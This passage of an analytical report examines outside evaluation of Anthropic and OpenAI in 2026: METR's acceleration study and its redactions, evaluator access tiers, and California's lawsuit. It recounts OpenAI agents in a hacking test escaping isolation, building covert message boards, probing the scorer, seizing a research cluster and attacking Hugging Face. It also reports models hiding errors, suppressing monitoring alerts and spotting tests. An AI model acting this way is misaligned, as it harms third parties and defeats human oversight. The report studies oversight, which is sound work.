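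The system card's claim was about the part of the speed-up that AI had caused, and METR's numbers do not clearly refute it. If the whole speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation at the two ends of METR's confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. METR also judged the interviews and surveys to be consistent with AI having doubled the pace. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI doubled the pace, and the card's statement that it had not was firmer than METR's data justify.

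The newest of the three internal models finished training in September or October, so the staff who wrote the card may not have had its scores. A statement that was reasonable in September could have been out of date by the time METR finished. Under the expiry rule in the AAL proposal, a new model this strong would have been a good reason to reopen the finding.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the team, went further than the report. She compared the report with Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including its status under that policy.

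### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR remained free to publish its high-level conclusions. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It disclosed both and added a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. However, METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

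Because the redactions are disclosed, readers know that the published evidence is incomplete and roughly where the gaps are, which they would not know if a company had simply edited the text. How much that helps depends on what the disclosure says. In May 2026, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers could therefore treat the published evidence as nearly the whole case, whereas they have to take much of the case in the November report on trust.

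Readers can still safely infer that Anthropic did not use its right to suppress the main conclusion, although the conclusion was awkward for the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. The AECI ratio and its margin of error are also public.

Readers cannot test the 80% estimate or the finding about bottlenecks against the evidence METR used, or tell which way the redacted evidence points. Thezvi reads METR as implying that the full case for a speed-up is stronger than the public one, and it may be. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together, so another evaluator with the same files might have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledges that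 the public has to rely on its judgement much more than METR would like.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a serious reason, but it could apply to almost any good evidence about acceleration, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a cut was necessary or just convenient. A second reader with access to the complete text could tell. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

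### Two agreements with different redaction rules

On 15 October, three weeks before METR's report came out, Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's publications and could require redactions only in "narrow, predefined categories", as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports in Spanish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. But METR's November report says that Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

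Both descriptions are accurate, because they concern different projects. The October terms apply to a METR team of evaluators now embedded at Anthropic. According to McCandlish, the acceleration study began well before that arrangement and is separate from it. The teams are also separate, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

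Under the October terms, METR might have been able to publish more of the acceleration study, because an analysis of bottlenecks does not clearly count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. But Anthropic also describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and much would depend on how the agreement words its categories. The first substantial report from the embedded team will be better evidence of how narrow those categories are.

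### Six evaluators and three tiers

The embedded team consists of six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough.

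This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is building for outside evaluators. CNA carried the Reuters account of who may publish what:

| Tier | Access | May the evaluator publish without approval? | Known members in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | No | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than the first tier | Yes, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public | None named |
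| Third | Similar to an employee's | Yes, on similar terms to the second tier | METR |

METR has the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. In the November report, METR could say how much its findings depended on missing evidence. METR can put more pressure on the company if it can also call a particular redaction unreasonable, because a pattern of such complaints would damage confidence in everything else the company publishes, though it would not restore the removed evidence.

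The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Interviews should be private because an employee may be less frank in front of a manager, and publication should be prompt because a finding about acceleration loses value within months. The November report came out one week after the assessment ended and was open about what it left out. METR's terms do not require that readers see the evidence, so a report can meet all of them and still leave the public unable to check its reasoning.

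### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes its own assessments of the dangers from its models, and METR lists five reviews of such assessments that it published between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, METR starts from Anthropic's text and checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions, whereas the acceleration study began with METR's own questions.

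METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. When reviewing Anthropic's early 2026 report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, judged the removals against four criteria, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report during the process, so METR issued two versions of its review, one for the text of 11 February and one for that of 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. This lets readers see which text each judgement applies to.

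The sharpest dispute began in May 2026, when METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk of AI automating the company's research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which 16 of its staff described how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found such self-reports hard to calibrate. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, that kind of speed-up was central to the findings of METR's own study.

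METR expected Anthropic to revise the public section, and later updated its own review. To confirm whether Anthropic corrected the section, a reader would have to compare its original text with the current one. According to METR's updated review, the section contained no specific redactions for it to judge, but relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had never made public, including internal tests, monitoring and the survey itself. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. This points to a gap in the usual treatment of redactions, because a company can also keep evidence from readers by summarising it, which a rule that covers only redactions would miss.

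The Risk Report of August 2026 also covered this topic. METR reviewed a public and a private version together with other non-public data, and published its review on 5 November, the same day as its acceleration study. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a more direct disagreement than the one over the Opus 5.5 card, because METR compared the published wording with what the company knew at the time. Redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, so readers can't tell how much the report understated the acceleration. METR's finding also came more than two months after the report, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

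SecureBio is checking a different part of the August report, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It had already published a pilot review of the previous edition. As a first-tier member, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is unclear how this fits with SecureBio's own rule against redactions that hide unfavourable findings. A right to approve a whole report is stronger than a right to redact it, since a company could delay or refuse publication without cutting anything. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

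### Who picks the evaluator

All of these evaluators work at Anthropic's invitation. In October, a Reuters article published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported the concern that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access, because developers choose who examines them. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR takes no payment for its work, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs developers to give it access.

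The negotiations gave some grounds for the worry. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications, even though Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". By 8 October Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have softened, and a week later it announced the terms for METR. (OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, and these too let it request redactions of confidential information, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.)

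Anthropic replied that Reuters's account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. It also says evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong.

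The reply addresses who controls the reports but not who chooses the evaluator. The tiers may even give Anthropic more influence over evaluators, because a new evaluator starts at a tier where Anthropic can block its report and depends on Anthropic for promotion to one where it cannot. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and no regulator has the power to place examiners at Anthropic.

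## OpenAI: outside checks during and after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI also decides which outsiders may examine it. In 2026 it agreed to three kinds of inside access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. In a separate pilot, they tested the system that monitors OpenAI's models for misbehaviour. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments, including one by Apollo Research.

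| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August | Four months |
| Outside staff | Three | Two | Six |
| Access | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Records for agreed models and periods, approved staff |
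| Money | No fee, about $400,000 in free API credits | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Publication | Full report, after redactions | Summary only, after redactions | Two reports, after redactions |
| May evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes | No | Yes |

### What OpenAI reported about the attack

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI system of unknown origin had broken into its servers. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the test with fewer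 safeguards than its public products have.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on a server meant for installing software. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed agents using this improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same server on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. They had the server rebuilt, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face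 breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

In its August account, OpenAI also described the main model differently, calling it an internal research model, similar in scale to Sol, that it had never intended to release. The distinction matters to customers because they would soon be using a pre-release model.

OpenAI attributed the attack partly to cheating and to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and probing of its systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

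### What METR and Redwood could establish

On 29 July the evaluators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what the models did and why, and whether they concealed it. OpenAI had requested one of the seven, which asked whether the test itself had contributed.

The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in a draft that this selection could have missed agents that used the board in other ways. OpenAI then invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main board. To test whether the new set was complete, the evaluators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that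 the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The messages also came from OpenAI, so this check shows only that two sets of company records agree.

METR published the results on the same day as OpenAI's account, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model and 5% were copies of Sol, which supports OpenAI's statement that the research model was the main driver.

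OpenAI and METR emphasize different motives. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already work out the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI describes the same mistaken belief later in its post. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that can already work them out.

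The evaluators also had to take much of what OpenAI told them on trust. They could not search OpenAI's systems or query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They relied on OpenAI's statements that the model was never meant for production and that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. Their review did not cover whether the model might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models.

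OpenAI had set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first messages in May and the last six days of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's admission. A company has little reason to invent such a failure, but outsiders can't tell whether it has admitted everything. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims, which readers could miss because the two reports came out on the same day.

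Another weakness is that the evaluators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data from an early chart. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have detected one.

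OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, while the private report had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. It acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

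According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. The August work did neither, so its findings are good evidence of what the agents did over one week but little evidence of whether something similar could happen again.

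### A pilot and its unverified repairs

The monitoring pilot began on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, the two worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary, on 22 October. The organisers intended the pilot to test deep access for outsiders, not to make the monitoring system transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

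The evaluators found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

A developer's report that it has repaired a fault is a new claim that needs new evidence, because the original test examined the system before the repair. The pilot examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the exercise. To check a repair, an evaluator would first repeat the original test on the new version, then try variations, because engineers sometimes block only the example they were shown. The evaluator would also run ordinary cases to make sure that the repair had not broken something that used to work. Finally, the evaluator should find out where OpenAI had installed the fix, because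 "production safeguards" may not include every system on which researchers run experimental models, and the July attack came from an internal test.

OpenAI's timeline shows a repair that failed because staff dealt with the route they knew about while agents were still looking for others. After the security incident of 5 July, staff closed a route that agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. On 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete, agents found another way onto the internet and created the new message board.

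Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a similar gap before the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an issue, and that outside testers in its own campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious attempts to bypass the safeguards and get hacking help. But the UK AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify that version. The campaigns are better evidence than a statement alone, but OpenAI organised them.

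Ten weeks passed between the end of the pilot and the public summary, probably long enough to retest at least the most serious weaknesses. Readers of the summary cannot judge what remains to be checked, because they have not seen the 61 pages and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about safeguards. Such claims include a claim that a safeguard now works.

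### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the announcement followed a lawsuit by California, and that OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. According to the announcement, assessors get some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved during training.

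In the first of its two assignments, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will set its own priorities within that run and may look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In the second assignment, METR will assess the monitors. The scope was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). This assessment would be a good time to check the summer's repairs, if OpenAI and METR agree to include them.

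Transluce will assess whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. The second study could find a problem the first would miss, because a company can run a good test and then ignore the result.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI directs the work, it would count as the company's own testing under the ISO/IEC definitions. The work could make the models safer without giving outsiders much independent evidence that they are safe.

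### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessment has two stages and covers four claims, each of which some piece of evidence could refute:

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training records in which a model earned reward for deceiving its developers |
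| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test that does |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | An attempt in the company's logs |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A case in which a model subverts controls but its written reasoning looks innocent |

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving detectable reasoning, a log with no flagged attempts would be little evidence that none had occurred. The second claim has the same problem as Apollo's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model often recognised that it was being tested. The first claim is already in some doubt for one model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began during its training to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors from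 users. Apollo would have to find out whether training rewarded this.

For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training. Apollo will also see relevant training data and test results, records of how staff intervened in training, and the behaviour that monitors flagged. It can speak to researchers who know the background, and it will have the tools and computing power to run its own experiments.

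Apollo plans two public reports, one on the first claim, about incentives in training, and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will also list questions Apollo could not assess. If the reports come out at different times, readers of the earlier one will know which claims are still unchecked, and OpenAI will find it harder to present a favourable result on training as approval of the whole model.

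Apollo's conclusions will be narrower than the claims in the table, because it may examine only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. A favourable finding on the third claim might mean only that the selected models made no detectable attempt during the selected weeks. OpenAI may also withhold material that is technically impractical to provide, poses a security risk or is valuable intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But intellectual property is a broad category, and in August it was OpenAI's reason for limiting how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote.

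### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in September. Apollo could ask for the monitor's records and, if they show the gap, report the finding on its own authority, subject to redactions. If Apollo cannot get the records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. Readers then get the information on the company's word or, if OpenAI refuses, learn only that something is missing. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or half-remembered detail, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that might embarrass it.

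In August, METR had more freedom than Apollo over what it could publish. It reported that, according to several OpenAI researchers, models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, a period outside the agreed scope. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed an attestation or independent proof to publish this. OpenAI would probably have agreed to attest to it, because it had already spoken publicly about the boards, but an assessor who learns something the company hasn't made public can't count on that agreement.

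Talking to staff is also valuable when nothing they say is published. Assessors can use documents and logs to answer the questions they think of, but employees can suggest better ones. In August, OpenAI's researchers explained how the company had put together the datasets, which made it easier for METR to judge what was missing. The team that noticed the message board in May had information that the leaders of the July response lacked, so an assessor who talked only to those leaders would probably have missed it too.

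Under the new arrangement, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know about any substantive conversation a worried employee had with Apollo.

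Some employees may be reluctant after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, in work that included dealings with an outside evaluator. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

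Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the dismissals were discouraging open discussion of safety. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

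OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, says an investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company declined to discuss individual cases. It promised to continue embedding outside assessors and said it was finalising their contracts.

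The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on sensitive information while doing a job that involves sharing it. Even if OpenAI was fully justified, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell assessors little. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an assessor would reduce that risk, as would a promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

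### The September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The phrase is vague, because few employees can see everything, but it suggests at least that an assessor can talk freely to staff and follow a question from one document to the next. Anthropic's October terms for METR come closer to that kind of access.

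Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the November assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short of the pledge, and pointed out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo believes that a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access to all relevant data and records, though it called the pilot an ambitious first step.

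OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. A reasonable argument for starting small is that a four-month trial could reveal practical problems before the company admits more outsiders. The terms also improve on those of the summer pilot, when the evaluators could publish only a summary and could not independently disclose redactions.

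Even so, the critics are right that the November terms do not provide the access Altman promised. Those terms may still lead to it, but OpenAI would need to say when assessors will get wider access and what that access will include. Unlike Transluce's follow-up study, the promise to deepen the relationships has no stated subject or year, so nobody can yet say when OpenAI would have broken it.

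## California and the Federal Trade Commission: regulators test claims already made

METR and Apollo examined Anthropic and OpenAI on terms each company had accepted, but a regulator with legal powers doesn't need a developer's agreement. Under verification by enforcement, developers publish safety and compliance claims without prior approval but must answer for any that prove false. A regulator can demand the records behind a claim, sue, and ask a court for fines or changes in how the company works. This approach depends on developers checking their claims carefully because they expect false ones to be caught.

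### What SB 53 makes a developer answer for

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the nation's first law regulating frontier developers. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

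A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

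SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

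Suppose a framework requires staff to review every alert from a monitoring system within a day, and the company says publicly that they do. If its records show a three-week backlog, the company has broken its framework and may also have made a misleading statement. Executives who had good reason to believe the reviews were on time could escape liability for the statement, but the company would still have broken its framework.

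Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. But each company writes its own framework, so a promise as loose as xAI's "may" clause gives the state little to enforce. Wording also mattered in an early dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI rejected the claim.

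Unlike Illinois, California does not require an outside audit. The state learns of problems from summaries of risk assessments for internally used models, from employees, whom the law protects against retaliation, and from incident reports, which are normally due within 15 days. The reporting duty is narrow and mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt.

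### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over that attack and other incidents. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, no other state had yet sued specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

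The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. For the fraudulent kind, the state has to show that a practice was likely to deceive the public, and does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to. These are the main assurances that California calls misleading:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment |
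| Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from doing damage outside | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| It monitored its models robustly | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and broke its own internal policies |

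The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them. Its best-supported allegation is about the missed warnings, because OpenAI admitted in August that staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in May. Whether the assurances were false depends on their exact wording and date. The claim of "constant oversight", for example, would be false if whole test runs went unwatched.

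Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that California accuses OpenAI of lacking the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. SB 53 would also let the state pursue this claim, because it concerns whether a developer followed its own framework. California may have preferred the older law because it lets a judge order changes and take away profits, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine. The older law also covers unlawful practices in general, so the state might still use it to bring SB 53 violations into the case.

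The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so California could win on this point even if all of the company's assurances were true. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants the court to find that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs what society gains from it.

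### The 80 losses of control

California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Mint notes that on 16 September OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the state is right, OpenAI either had not applied that promise to all of these incidents or was still investigating some of them.

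IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that looks up an answer on a forbidden website and an agent that steals passwords might each count as one loss of control. Such counts can also vary widely. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and similar events.

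The nonprofits open their case with news reports and the companies' own public statements. California had a subpoena before it sued, so it can cite something OpenAI told the state but not the public. The nonprofits can demand documents only after filing. Under this law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

California also relies heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint mentions OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that sees its disclosures used against it may publish less. Regulators could reduce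 that risk by seeking lower penalties when a company reports a problem promptly. A legal duty to report incidents would also help if it covered more than SB 53's does.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told AP that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

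Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the central allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements misled people when it made them. Safeguards added in August don't show what oversight existed in June. OpenAI had not addressed the disputed assurances one by one in these public replies, though it will have to respond to them in court.

On 22 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed the suit in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

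If California wins, OpenAI could have to change how it tests models, give up profits from the practices at issue, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In a California case about surgical mesh, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million. Any penalty may therefore depend more on how often OpenAI repeated its assurances than on how often its agents escaped.

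### The federal rule: evidence first

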